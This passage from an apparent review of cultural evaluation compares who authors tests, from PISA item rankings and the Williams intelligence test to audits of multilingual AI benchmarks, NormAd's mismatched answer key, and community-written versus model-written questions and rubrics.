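The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) provides a similar experiment. While preparing the 2006 science test, it invited each country to rate the trial questions from 1 to 5 by priority for inclusion. Adams, Berezner and Jakubowski (2010), in *Analysis of PISA 2006 Preferred Items Ranking Using the Percent-Correct Method*, treated each country's top-rated questions as its own version of the test. They added the 22 questions carried over from earlier rounds, which countries had not rated, and ranked all the countries on each version.

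Their tables allow the comparison for 47 countries. On its own version, 16 countries ranked higher than on the full set of 103 questions, 15 ranked lower and 16 stayed where they were. Only 14 moved by more than one place. The largest movements were these:

| Country | Rank on all 103 questions | Median rank across countries' versions | Rank on its own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macao-China | 18 | 14 | 11 |
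| Lithuania | 34 | 30 | 28 |
| Greece | 38 | 36 | 33 |
| Slovak Republic | 31 | 34 | 35 |

The middle column separates the effect of having a local choose the questions from the effect of having anyone choose them. Macao climbed seven places on its own version but would have climbed four on a typical country's. Slovakia ranked lower on its own experts' selection than on a typical foreign one. Adams and colleagues add that most of the larger shifts are within sampling error, and that they occurred among mid-ranked countries with similar results.

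They conclude that experts can't identify in advance which items will help their country. That goes further than their design allows, because the countries said which questions deserved a place in the test and were not asked to predict which ones their pupils would do well on. A Greek expert may have given a topic top priority because Greek pupils were weak at it.

The experiment may also understate how much the choice of questions can matter. All the versions shared 22 questions. The organisers had already used the countries' ratings to decide which trial questions to keep, so some unpopular ones had probably gone before the analysis began. The authors worked for the OECD and for the Australian Council for Educational Research, which helped to develop PISA, and both organisations had an interest in finding the rankings sound. However, all the numbers are in the paper, so anyone can check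 them.

When the 22 shared questions are left out, the rankings become much less stable. Germany gave its top rating to only eight new questions. On those eight, Chinese Taipei fell from 6th to 33rd, Japan from 5th to 29th and Korea from 11th to 36th, compared with their ranks on all the new questions. Germany itself rose only from 12th to 11th. On the United Kingdom's eight favourites, Croatia came 6th instead of 27th. Finland came first on every country's selection.

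Adams and colleagues conclude that a test needs a large pool of items to accommodate different preferences. They think PISA's roughly 100 questions for a main subject and 30 for a minor one are enough to limit the influence of any single country's views.

### A test written by an insider

Williams wrote the 100 items of the Black Intelligence Test of Cultural Homogeneity for Black Americans, rather than choosing them from a common pool. He drew on their speech and experience, and intended the test to be fairer to them than the tests then in use.

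Matarazzo and Wiens (1977), in *Black Intelligence Test of Cultural Homogeneity and Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale Scores*, gave the Black Intelligence Test to 17 Black and 66 white police applicants in Portland, Oregon, who also took the Wechsler scale, a standard intelligence test. The applicants were mostly in their early twenties and had an average of two and a half years of college.

| Group | Number | Mean on the Williams test (out of 100) | Mean Wechsler IQ |
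|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 6 | 86.7 | 110.2 |
| Black men | 11 | 83.9 | 101.6 |
| White women | 16 | 60.9 | 117.2 |
| White men | 50 | 64.1 | 117.8 |

The white applicants averaged about 13 points higher than the Black applicants on the Wechsler scale, but about 22 points lower on the Williams test. So changing the author, and with him the content, reversed which group scored higher. A correlational analysis found no relation between scores on the two tests. Black applicants' scores also bunched in the upper half of the Williams test's range, so the test did little to distinguish among them. Matarazzo and Wiens recommended against using it to select Black recruits.

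The missing correlation is weaker evidence against the test than it may seem. Williams built his test because he thought the existing ones measured Black people's abilities badly, so it shouldn't have to agree with them. A real correlation of 0.4 would also usually go undetected with 17 people. The bunched scores are a more serious problem, because an employer choosing among 17 applicants needs scores that differ, whether or not the Wechsler scale can be trusted. Neither result shows what the test measures. Finding that out would take an external criterion, such as later performance on the police force.

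White applicants' scores, however, varied widely. Matarazzo and Wiens therefore suggested using the test instead to measure how much white applicants knew about Black culture. Used that way, it has a sensible construct, and Black applicants' high scores count in its favour, since people who live in a culture ought to do well on a test of it.

That second use closely resembles a cultural benchmark. The AI model is like the white police applicant, and the benchmark measures how well it knows other people's way of life. Williams's case suggests that an insider can write such a test successfully, and that a test insiders find easy may still distinguish well among outsiders. The evidence comes from one small sample of well-educated young adults applying to the same police force, so the sizes of the gaps may not hold elsewhere.

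### Rules for moving a test between cultures

Psychologists more often adapt an existing test than write a new one. The International Test Commission (ITC), an association that sets standards for testing, began drafting guidelines for this in 1994, according to *International Test Commission guidelines for test adaptation*, and published a first edition in 2005. The current edition, *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), has 18 guidelines in six groups: three on conditions to settle before the work starts, five on test development, four on confirmation, and two each on administration, on scoring and interpretation, and on documentation.

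Adapting a test involves more than translating it. Thirteen of the 18 guidelines fall outside test development, including seven on what happens before it or the evidence collected afterwards. Specialist fields have built on the guidelines. *ITC Guidelines Neuropsychology Application* (2024), produced by a working group of the International Neuropsychological Society, applies them section by section to tests of memory, attention and other mental functions.

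BLEnD's question about Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria is an example of what happens when a team settles too little before starting work. An adapted benchmark can also fail later, even after good preparation, for example because the translated wording is stilted. Translated AI benchmarks have had both kinds of problem.

### From pupils to models

The results about item pools carry over most directly to AI benchmarks, because they depend more on arithmetic than on psychology. A benchmark that reports separate scores for small topics has the same problem as Germany's eight questions. CAB-Igbo averages about 49 questions per domain, so a model's rank in a domain could easily depend on which questions its authors wrote.

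The finding that rankings barely move is harder to transfer to cultural AI benchmarks. Countries in TIMSS and PISA chose questions from a common pool that many of them had helped create, and the subjects were mathematics and science, which schools everywhere teach in broadly similar ways. Two teams writing separate benchmarks about Kano might share no questions, and there is far more room for disagreement about life in Kano than about fractions. Rankings can also stay stable while scores change a lot, as with Singapore's 80-point gain on its own science items.

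Testing for differential item functioning is difficult with models because the method compares two groups of examinees, and there are too few models to make the groups large enough. An evaluator could compare ten models from Chinese companies with ten from American ones, but with groups of that size the standard error of a difference in percent correct is around 22 points. The 20-point gap on the railway-map question could not be distinguished from chance. Models also train on much of the same web text, so twenty models provide less information than twenty unrelated people. A more promising use of the method is to have residents answer the questions too, and look for items that are unexpectedly hard for particular groups, such as young people or villagers.

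A Wechsler score is meaningful because it compares a person with others of about the same age. There is no equivalent group for a model that scores 70 percent on a cultural benchmark. Residents' scores can serve as a reference point, but not as a norm in the same sense, because a model that answers questions for people in forty countries isn't meant to match the average resident of one.

Tests for people and tests for models differ most in what counts as unfair. Testers worry that an intelligence test will penalise children for where they grew up, but nobody owes a model an equal chance. If a model does badly on Igbo questions because its training data contained little about the Igbo, that is the weakness the evaluator wanted to find. Any unfairness is to the people who will use the model, when a test omits or misstates their way of life and so makes the model look better prepared for them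 than it is.

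## Audits of existing benchmarks: who wrote them and what they contain

TIMSS and PISA published which country chose which questions. Few makers of AI benchmarks publish anything comparable, so researchers mostly learn about the authors from audits. An auditor collects finished benchmarks and records the same features for each one, such as its languages, the institutions behind it and whether it was translated from English. Audits can establish who made a benchmark and what went into it, but not what other authors would have written.

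### Where the authors work

The largest audit covers 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, had a language model screen a preprint archive for benchmarks that went beyond English, then checked its selection by hand. Institutions in 148 countries made the benchmarks, but China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States together produced at least 40 percent of them. Among those five, only China's share grew steadily, from 10.4 percent in 2021 to 16.4 percent in 2024. Academic institutions released about 70 percent of the benchmarks.

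Medical benchmarks come from fewer places. *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmarking project for inclusive healthcare, sorted 388 of them by the country of the first listed institution. The United States accounted for 37 percent and China for 32 percent, and 88 percent of the benchmarks included English. Popular benchmarks may be narrower still. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper on power in AI evaluation, cites Kraft, Simon and Schimmler's analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, which found that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Several of the 20 had a disproportionate number of questions about men and about Western places.

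All these country figures are based on where authors' employers are. An Igbo doctoral student in Edinburgh counts as British, and an engineer from Mumbai who writes questions about weddings in Nagaland counts as Indian. Sorting by country would make the student an outsider and the engineer an insider, which is backwards for most purposes. The country shares therefore don't show how many cultural benchmarks have insiders as authors, though they do give a fair idea of where the money and research jobs are.

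Geography may also matter because of where training data comes from. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited nearly 4,000 public training datasets. North American and European organisations accounted for 93 percent of the text, and African and South American organisations for less than 0.2 percent of the material. If the tests come from the same places as the training data, both may leave out the same things, and a model's score won't reflect those gaps.

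### Two audits that seem to disagree about translation

Wu and colleagues found that 61.4 percent of benchmarks were not translated. In a Microsoft Research India audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks, Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 56 percent of the material was translated from English, 36 percent was natively written and 8 percent was partly adapted.

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. Suppose one team translates an English test into 40 languages, and ten other teams each write a test in their own language. Ten of the eleven papers then describe natively written tests, but 40 of the 50 pairs of dataset and language are translated. Wu and colleagues counted papers. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted pairs, because 22 of their 51 benchmarks are collections that reuse existing datasets. When they count each of their 242 datasets once, 53 percent are original and 35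 percent are translated, which is much closer to the larger audit.

The count by pairs is more useful for judging how well a model serves speakers of a particular language, because it reflects which tests exist in that language. It also shows which languages depend most on translation. Only about 20 percent of pairs are natively written for the languages with the fewest digital resources, compared with about 40 percent for the ten best-resourced languages. Sub-Saharan Africa nevertheless has the highest native share of any region, because teams wrote datasets specifically for African languages.

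"Natively written" only means that a test was first written in the language it tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that a native dataset can still be culturally shallow, for example if its questions come from Wikipedia. The people who check it may also not be native speakers. *MSQA* (2026), a factual benchmark in 11 languages whose makers describe it as natively sourced, lists native speakers as the preferred reviewers but also allows people with an advanced certificate, such as the top level of the Korean proficiency test. Under that rule, a translator in Osaka with the certificate could judge whether a question about Korean life is culturally appropriate.

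Companies rarely report results on natively written benchmarks when they release models. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found no multilingual benchmark results in 35 percent of them. The most cited multilingual datasets each appeared in four of the 23 reports, and natively written, culturally grounded datasets appeared in almost none.

### Insiders without a record

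Uppadhyay and colleagues write that researchers are the main creators of these datasets but don't say how large their share is. They found that only 8 of the 51 benchmarks report details such as where the annotators came from, their ethnicity or their education, and that 17 report what the annotators earned.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, extracted this audit's data from each benchmark's paper, and people then checked it, so the audit has no information about annotators when a paper didn't describe them. The audit also contains at least one arithmetic error, giving 48 of 219 languages as 37 percent instead of 22 percent.

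Uppadhyay and colleagues observe that the few benchmarks with detailed records of their annotators, such as CulturalBench and Aya, also tend to score highest on cultural grounding. They take this to mean that openness about annotators is associated with validity. That may be true, but the auditors judged grounding from the same papers that describe the annotators, so a team that describes its annotators at length gets more credit than one that did equally careful work and wrote two lines about it.

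*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) documents the same gap in more detail for bias benchmarks, which test models for stereotypes. It reviews 106 papers published up to the end of 2024, which used 124 benchmarks in languages other than English. The papers' own authors did a significant part of the writing or adapting in 59 benchmarks. Annotators or experts took part in 34, crowdworkers took part in 21, and 30 used language technology such as machine translation. Some benchmarks fall into more than one of these groups.

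They then sorted the same 124 benchmarks by how openly the makers dealt with culture. In 45, the makers explained which cultural problems they met and how they handled them. In 14, the makers ignored culture. In the remaining 65, slightly more than half, the makers involved insiders but did not record what the insiders changed.

In the documented cases, people who knew the place changed what the benchmark measured, which suggests what may be missing from the others. A Korean team replaced rugby with basketball in items about sport and gender. French researchers deleted items that linked gay people with the colour pink and with cooking, because they found no such stereotype in France. Indian teams added caste, which English bias tests leave out, and a Chinese team added household registration. In another project, workshops with women in rural India produced the association of men with curiosity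 and women with reserve.

For the other 65, a reader can't tell how much the insiders changed. If they made few or no changes, the team may have asked them only about grammar, or the draft may already have been good.

Authors did much of the work on 59 benchmarks, but this is not evidence that outsiders wrote them, because many of these authors come from the country they write about. A Bulgarian team, for instance, wrote prompts about Bulgaria's ethnic minorities from its own knowledge of the country. Its members are insiders to Bulgaria but not necessarily to those minorities. Gamboa and colleagues also report the criticism that a few authors know only some of the relevant stereotypes, which applies to insiders too. Some communities have no benchmark authors at all. The survey found no bias benchmark in Hausa, the main language of Kano, although it is among the 35 most widely spoken languages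 in the world.

### One contributor and 117 Colombian towns

SimpleQA, OpenAI's factual benchmark, shows how much one contributor can affect a test's contents, though it isn't a cultural evaluation. A single contributor supplied 117 questions about Colombian municipalities, or one in 37 of the benchmark's 4,326 questions. Zahra and colleagues count 362 questions that refer to the Global South, or 8.4 percent of the total. Without the 128 about Colombia, the number falls to 234, or 5.4 percent.

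The rules for writing items probably encouraged this. Each question needed one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and OpenAI selected questions partly because its own models struggled with them. The founding date of a small town suits both requirements, and a contributor who has found a list of towns can quickly write more questions like it.

Hardly anyone in the Global North knows when the Colombian town of Sonsón was founded, although Zahra and colleagues describe SimpleQA's topics as "familiar to Global North annotators". They don't identify the contributor who wrote the cluster of similar questions, and that person may well be Colombian. The cluster is therefore good evidence that one person's habits can shape a benchmark, but it doesn't show how insiders and outsiders differ. A limit on similar questions from each contributor would have prevented the cluster, whoever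 wrote it.

The paper's wider claims rest on a rubric that Zahra and colleagues designed themselves. It gives each question 0 to 2 points on six dimensions, such as whether it assumes a Western point of reference and whether oral tradition could answer it. More points mean a less culturally responsive question. Their most prominent claim is that every SimpleQA question requires verification in English-language archives. On that dimension, 2 points mean "Only English archival sources can answer" and 1 point means "Primarily English; alternatives exist". All 4,326 questions received 1 point, so by the rubric's wording alternatives exist for every question, which contradicts the claim.

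Zahra and colleagues explain that they gave 1 point instead of 2 because a small number of questions have Wikipedia entries in other languages. But then only those questions should have received 1 point and the rest 2, so it looks as if nobody scored this dimension question by question. An automatic procedure made the first pass over the whole set. Two people also scored a sample of 52 questions, and at least one of them must have given some questions a different score, because the statistic that measures their agreement can't be calculated unless the scores vary. Zahra and colleagues also sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' replies, and all of them received exactly 1 on this dimension, although nearly a quarter were not in English.

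On two other dimensions, individualist framing and the absence of the Global South, the two people agreed less often than chance would predict. The paper also reports that questions about the Global South outside Colombia score worse than questions about the Global North, at 1.60 points versus 0.83. The three groups in that comparison add up to all 4,326 questions, so it must still include the Colombian ones.

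The source counts are more reliable. Encyclopedias are the primary source for 72.8 percent of SimpleQA's questions, and community or social sources for fewer than one in a thousand. These counts support the more modest conclusion that SimpleQA mostly tests what reference works have recorded.

To show that their rubric can recognise better questions, Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 of their own, ten each from oral traditions, Global South history, non-Western science and mathematics, community knowledge and contested subjects. These questions averaged 0.64 points on the rubric, against 1.78 for SimpleQA.

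The comparison is largely circular, because the same team wrote the rubric and the questions, and chose subjects that the rubric was built to reward. The dimension on English sources accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14 points between the two sets, since every SimpleQA question scored 1 on it and every new question scored 0. The other five dimensions together differ little, averaging 0.78 for SimpleQA and 0.64 for the new questions. The comparison does show that the rubric can give a low score, which is the purpose Zahra and colleagues state for it. They also acknowledge that an outside benchmark such as MSQA or CulturalBench would have made a better comparison. The study analyses questions, not models' answers, so it doesn't show whether any model would rank differently on the two sets.

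### Faults that remain when locals take part

AlKhamissi and colleagues read 20 benchmarks closely rather than surveying a larger number, and found six recurring faults. The marks in their 21-row results table add up as follows.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| The material or the people come from platforms such as Reddit, whose users are mostly Western and urban | Nearly all |
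| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Survey scales or yes/no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| A country stands for a culture | 6 |
| The majority's answer counts as the correct one | 6 |
| Questions lack historical or social context | 4 |

This is one team's interpretation, and the text and the table don't always match. For example, the text criticises the stereotype benchmark BBQ for ignoring social history, but the table doesn't mark it for lack of context. The numbers are best taken as a rough guide to which faults are common. The team also doesn't connect any fault to a model's score.

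It is still informative about authorship, because many of the benchmarks had experts or native speakers among their annotators. BLEnD, which gathered questions and answers from local people, has three of the faults. CulturalBench, which had people write its questions and others verify them independently, has two. A resident of Kano can give excellent answers for a benchmark organised by country, but can't change how it is organised. Whoever defined the concept makes that decision, and insiders seldom have that role.

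An insider who did have it might make the same choice. People everywhere talk about their own country as if it had one culture, and a team in Lagos might write about "Nigerian weddings" as readily as a team in London would. Recruiting annotators from villages instead of online platforms would help with the first fault in the table, but only a different definition would help with the fourth.

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi and colleagues mainly propose that social scientists help lead every stage, from defining the problem to evaluating models. They also recommend designing scenarios with cultural insiders, though the title mentions only the profession. Anthropologists are often outsiders to the people they study, but they would contribute their training in noticing when a category doesn't fit.

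### A rule the model never sees

NormAd, one of those benchmarks, has a different kind of fault. It gives models stories about etiquette and asks whether a character's behaviour is acceptable, with yes, no or neither as the possible answers. The model sees each story in three versions. One gives a specific rule of etiquette, another gives a country and a general value such as respect for the host's time, and the last gives only a country. Models do worse with less information, but that may not mean they don't know the country's customs.

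*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines how a benchmark's makers constructed the 797 of its 2,615 items whose correct answer is "neither", labeled Neutral in the answer key. The makers paired each story with a rule from a different cultural region so that the rule would be irrelevant to the story, and "neither" was meant to show that the rule doesn't apply.

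In one of these items, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The story is paired with a rule about dressing neatly and avoiding old or dirty clothes, and the correct answer is Neutral because the rule is irrelevant to the story. The country-only version omits the rule and tells the model only that the country is Peru, which is incidental, since the story was originally about Austria. A model that sensibly answers that Maria's behaviour is acceptable in Peru is marked wrong, because the answer key is still Neutral.

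A model that judged every other item correctly but never answered "neither" would score 69.5 percent on the country-only version. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in the audit, scored 65 percent, with about 94 percent of the yes and no items right and none of the Neutral ones. A reader who saw only the 65 percent would think it knew much less about etiquette than it does.

Singh and colleagues argue that the single answer combines judgements of applicability (whether the norm bears on the action) and conformity (whether the action follows the norm). They wrote a separate two-option question for each and put both to seven models. They scored the answers with Youden's J, which adds the share of correct answers in each of the two classes and subtracts 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect record gives 1. The table shows averages over the seven models.

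| What the model sees | Overall accuracy on the original question | Neutral items correct | Applicability (J) | Conformity (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 78% | 47% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| A country and a general value | 61% | 14% | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| A country only | 55% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Given only a country, the models are close to chance at judging applicability but far better than chance at judging conformity. One would expect this if the prompt left out the information needed to judge applicability but only some of what helps in judging conformity.

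In Singh and colleagues' results, overall accuracy falls by 24 percentage points between the rule version and the country-only version. Neutral items account for about 13 of those points, items whose answer is no for about 9, and items whose answer is yes for 2. Singh and colleagues conclude that the lost accuracy is mostly a problem of applicability, but nearly half of it comes from the yes and no items, where the models may lack cultural knowledge.

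The choice of author could matter for those items. In one of them, Alice confirms the time of a visit in the United Kingdom and arrives ten minutes late. The answer key lists this as unacceptable. Many British people would disagree, and some would think it rude to arrive any earlier.

However, a British or Peruvian author would do little to improve the Neutral items. Even if an Austrian wrote the story about Maria, a Peruvian wrote the rule about clothes, and both described their countries perfectly, the key would still be "neither" and the country-only version would still omit the rule. The model would still lose a mark for a reasonable answer. The mistake is a mismatch between the key and the prompt, which knowledge of Peru would not fix. Singh and colleagues found the problem in NormAd's corrected release, in which 219 of the Neutral stories had been regenerated.

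Clearer wording helps more when the prompt contains the information needed to answer. When Singh and colleagues added a sentence explaining that "neither" means the norm doesn't apply, the share of Neutral items answered correctly rose by 33 percentage points in the version with the rule but by only 12 in the country-only version. The models also became more likely to answer "neither" when it was wrong. Some of the gain seems to come from telling the models they can answer "neither", since a vague sentence that didn't define it also raised the share.

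Even the separate questions don't work for every model. The five small models tended to say that a rule didn't apply when the character had broken it. When shown the rule, they said this 38 points more often for violations than for good behaviour, although the rule was equally relevant to both. The two frontier models showed no such gap. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that a future benchmark label applicability explicitly, define every answer option, and report the two judgements separately, along with the size of this gap. Any competent author could follow this advice, regardless of where they are from.

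Insiders could have caught the fault if they had checked the items exactly as the models receive them. A Peruvian who read about Maria without the rule would presumably say that her manners were fine, which would obviously contradict the answer key. An outsider would notice the contradiction just as quickly. NormAd reports no human baseline for the country-only version, so it isn't known how people would score on it.

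## Comparisons of different authors working on the same subject

A few teams went further than the audits by giving the same task to different authors and comparing the results. No team changed only the author. Most compared work by community members with a language model's output or with lists researchers had drawn up. Together, the studies cover most stages of an evaluation, from defining the concept to scoring the outputs.

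### A definition of erasure

A model can harm a social group by writing as if its members or its history did not matter. Emily Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research call this erasure. They define a statement as erasure if it disempowers a group by presenting people as more alike than they are, and so entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. They list twelve patterns of erasure. Six play down inequality, for example by denying that a group has suffered, and the other six blur groups together, deny that they exist, or shut people out.

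*Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops in New York that tried out this definition with 23 people. The participants described their own experiences, wrote their own definitions and made up examples. They then sorted a set of statements into erasure, other harm and no harm before reading the researchers' definition.

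The participants' own definitions of erasure largely matched the finished one, and also described it as a harm to groups that affects their standing. One participant recalled saying he was Taiwanese and being told he was Chinese. The participants' examples fell under six of the twelve patterns. Nobody gave an example of the other six, which concern exclusion and the refusal of special treatment. Participants accepted these six when they read the list, with some reservations about exclusion. This acceptance is weaker evidence than the examples because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, people who saw the finished definition tended to say it looked reasonable.

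Most of the disagreement was about borderline cases. Participants thought that a notice limiting an event to women was exclusion but not erasure. They changed their minds when a version of the notice told trans women to make their own spaces, because it denied that trans women are women. They also wanted to count failing to credit a culture for what it created as erasure, as when someone sells mahjong to white customers as an original invention.

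The workshop leaders described a model that writes about a man and a woman whenever a user asks for a love story. A participant said it would be erasure if the model still did so after a hundred requests. This suggestion would change the instrument more deeply than the others, because Corvi's patterns apply to single statements. A scorer who followed them could read all hundred stories and find nothing wrong.

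The match between the two groups may be partly due to who was in them. Four of the workshop study's six authors had helped write the definition, and one of the four advised on whether apparent gaps in it were real or misunderstandings, though she took no part in the main analysis. The participants were also rather like the researchers, since 18 of the 23 had a degree and 11 used AI in their jobs. Nguyen and colleagues recruited widely in New York rather than from one community, so their results don't show what people in Ebonyi would consider erasure. They also did not build an instrument, so it isn't known whether the participants' changes would alter any model's score.

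### Rubrics for six objects

Johnson and colleagues compared authors at the next stage, where a definition becomes a list of criteria. They worked with ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group looked at images of two objects from its own life, or heard the images described, and explained what made a picture acceptable. The researchers turned the explanations into yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet all of them to pass. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write a rubric for each object.

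The two rubrics for a braille notetaker, a portable device for reading and writing braille, contradict each other. GPT-4o's rubric required a screen or display for visual feedback, while the blind participants' rubric ruled out electronic screens because they are no use to a blind person. An image must meet every criterion to pass a rubric, so hardly any image could pass both.

The rubrics for the Kasavu saree, a traditional garment from Kerala, are much closer. Both ask for a white or cream cloth with a golden border. They differ mainly in fabric, as GPT-4o allowed cotton or silk, while the Keralan participants insisted on cotton.

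GPT-4o's rubric for the mridangam, a drum in South Indian classical music, left out the black disc on each drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. When the team later scored images from five image generators, four of the generators had left the disc off every drum. Images from the fifth failed mostly because of decorative patterns on the drum's body, where GPT-4o's rubric allowed minimal carvings. A team using GPT-4o's rubric would probably have overlooked the main fault in each generator's images.

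An outsider with a good reference book could have supplied the black disc criterion, but other criteria depend on what people want. Braille notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one. The blind participants preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, partly because this fitted their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. GPT-4o correctly accepted either keyboard, and more knowledge of the devices would not have revealed the participants' preference.

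The comparison is small. Johnson and colleagues took one rubric per object from GPT-4o, and the paper's first author, together with colleagues who belonged to the communities, judged how these differed from the community rubrics. A team member checked the community rubrics by applying them to the workshop images, and the results matched the majority judgment of participants on more than 80 percent of the images. The researchers acknowledge that they built the rubrics from those same judgments, so a good match was likely.

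The match is also less impressive because participants rejected most images. The rubrics matched the majority of participants on 83 percent of the Indian images and 90 percent of the British ones, but rejecting every image would have matched on 70 and 75 percent. The mridangam rubric did reject all sixteen images.

Johnson and colleagues dropped criteria on which participants disagreed, such as whether a blind person's cane may have red tape. The rubrics therefore contain only what a small group agreed on, which could be the view of its dominant members. The team scored new images with the community rubrics only, so the study did not measure how much GPT-4o's rubrics would have changed a generator's score.

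A team member and GPT-4o each applied the community rubrics to the same 300 new images, 50 of each object. On average, the human passed about 15 percent of the images and GPT-4o about 22 percent. The human rejected every image of the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat from Kerala, while GPT-4o passed 17 percent. They agreed on whether a cane was white in 98 percent of images, but on whether braille dots formed readable characters in only 39 percent. A precise criterion written by a community can still produce a misleading score if the scorer can't tell whether an image meets it.

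### Questions by native speakers and by GPT-4 Turbo

The most detailed comparison of item writers comes from Indonesia. *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (Putri, Haznitrama et al., 2024) compares multiple-choice questions written by native speakers with questions written by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Both were given the same five categories, such as food and history, with the same 150 concepts in each. Six people wrote in Indonesian and six in Sundanese, a language of western Java with about 34 million speakers. All twelve had lived in the relevant region for at least 15 years.

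People wrote questions about particular local kinds of crackers, such as *kerupuk rambak*, while GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about what crackers are usually made of. Putri and colleagues conclude that the model's questions show adequate general knowledge but less cultural depth.

Their vocabulary count supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. The human questions contain 8,596 distinct words or word pieces, and the machine's contain 6,677. The paper reports that 40 percent of the human vocabulary also occurs in the machine's questions, and 65 percent of the machine's in the human ones. Both percentages should give the same number of shared words, but the first gives about 3,400 and the second about 4,300, so at least one must be wrong. The human set also has a third more questions, which would make its vocabulary larger in any case.

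In a sample of GPT-4 Turbo's questions, the team found that 69 percent of the Indonesian ones had no errors, compared with only 51 percent of the Sundanese ones. Many of the Indonesian errors were typos. In Sundanese, the model often wrote awkward sentences, and nearly a third of its sets of answer options were partly in the wrong language.

A cheaper method did far worse in Sundanese. The team had GPT-4 Turbo adapt questions from an American test to Indonesian life, then used Google Translate to put them into Sundanese. Only 15 percent of those questions were free of errors. The adaptations also relied heavily on a few local substitutes, especially the Komodo dragon, which replaced the beaver in one question.

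There is no equivalent error rate for the human-written questions, because the team corrected them before release. The first drafts did have faults. One writer asked which type of restaurant is the most famous in the world, which has nothing to do with Indonesia. Another asked which cake people serve at Eid, but every answer option was correct.

Putri and colleagues then tested a range of models on both sets, and the models generally scored higher on the machine-written questions. The difference was especially large for a model trained mainly on English data, and it shrank as models improved, most clearly among OpenAI's models. Scores changed little when the team corrected a sample of the machine-written questions, so the errors don't explain why those questions were easier.

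The human questions probably drew on knowledge that weaker models lacked and stronger ones were beginning to acquire. If so, the two sets would differ most for the models that most need testing. But a harder test isn't necessarily better, and nobody compared either set of scores with how well the models served Sundanese speakers.

The team generated the data in late 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo was new. A limited search of papers since 2025 found none that repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

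### Stories in Javanese and Sundanese

The closest study to a repetition uses models from 2024. In *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025) had native speakers and six language models write very short stories, each with a right and a wrong ending. The native speakers also corrected stories that Google Translate had translated from Indonesian, and replaced names, buildings and food with local ones. Two native speakers then rated 50 stories from each source in each language. The table shows, for some of the sources, the percentage of stories that both raters accepted.

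| Source of the stories | Sundanese: correct | Sundanese: culturally relevant | Javanese: correct | Javanese: culturally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 100% | 96% | 100% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86% | 92% | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 70% | 54% | 44% |
| Translated, then corrected by native speakers | 100% | 14% | 100% | 18% |

The two best models matched the native speakers on cultural relevance. With 50 stories per source, the standard error of a difference such as 66 versus 74 percent is about nine points, so the Javanese figures don't show that Claude did better than people. The models also had help from insiders, since their prompts included topics from an existing Indonesian cultural test and sample stories that the team had translated and adapted by hand.

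The native speakers' stories scored perfectly for correctness partly because they had already been filtered. A colleague had tried to pick the right ending of each one, and Pranida and colleagues discarded those the colleague got wrong. This removed 71 of the 600 Javanese stories, or 12 percent. Claude's Javanese stories, which weren't filtered this way, had an error rate of 8 percent. The two tests aren't the same, but people and the best models may have been closer in accuracy than the table suggests.

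The bottom row compares native speakers as writers and as correctors. Raters found 96 percent of the Sundanese stories culturally relevant when native speakers wrote them from scratch, but 14 percent when native speakers corrected translated stories, even though the language of the corrected stories was flawless. Part of the gap comes from the topics, since the writers had a list of cultural subjects such as weddings and farming, while the translated stories were chosen at random from an Indonesian set. But people correcting a finished story on a generic topic can do little to make it about Sundanese life.

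### Two versions of a bias test

*GPT is Not an Annotator* (2024) compares models' scores on human-made and GPT-made versions of two social bias tests, to see whether the models that do worse on one version also do worse on the other. One of the tests is WinoQueer, which measures bias against LGBTQ+ people.

If the two versions measured the same thing, models that scored high on one would score high on the other. On WinoQueer, a model's score on the human version accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in scores on the GPT version (R² = 0.14). On the other test the relation was moderate. The relation was weaker for some groups, and for stereotypes about lesbians the R² was zero.

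The low R² is stronger evidence that changing the author changed what the test measures than a difference in difficulty would be. But each model contributes only one data point, so the exact figure is uncertain, and a GPT version that measured the same thing with more noise would also produce a low R². The result concerns models from 2024 or earlier, and a better model might extract the stereotypes more faithfully.

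### Asking people an open question

To write an item about a stereotype, a person has to know that the stereotype exists. Researchers had made two lists of stereotypes for India. For one, they paired groups with characteristics and had Indian annotators mark which pairs were real stereotypes. For the other, a language model suggested the pairs and people checked them. Together the lists covered 27 identity terms (words for groups of people, such as "Punjabi").

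*Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) instead asked students at public universities in four regions of India to write down stereotypes they knew. The 655 usable responses make up SPICE, a set of more than 2,000 stereotypes. It includes about 500 identity terms that neither earlier list has. Many of these terms combine two identities, such as Brahmin women or Kashmiri Pandits.

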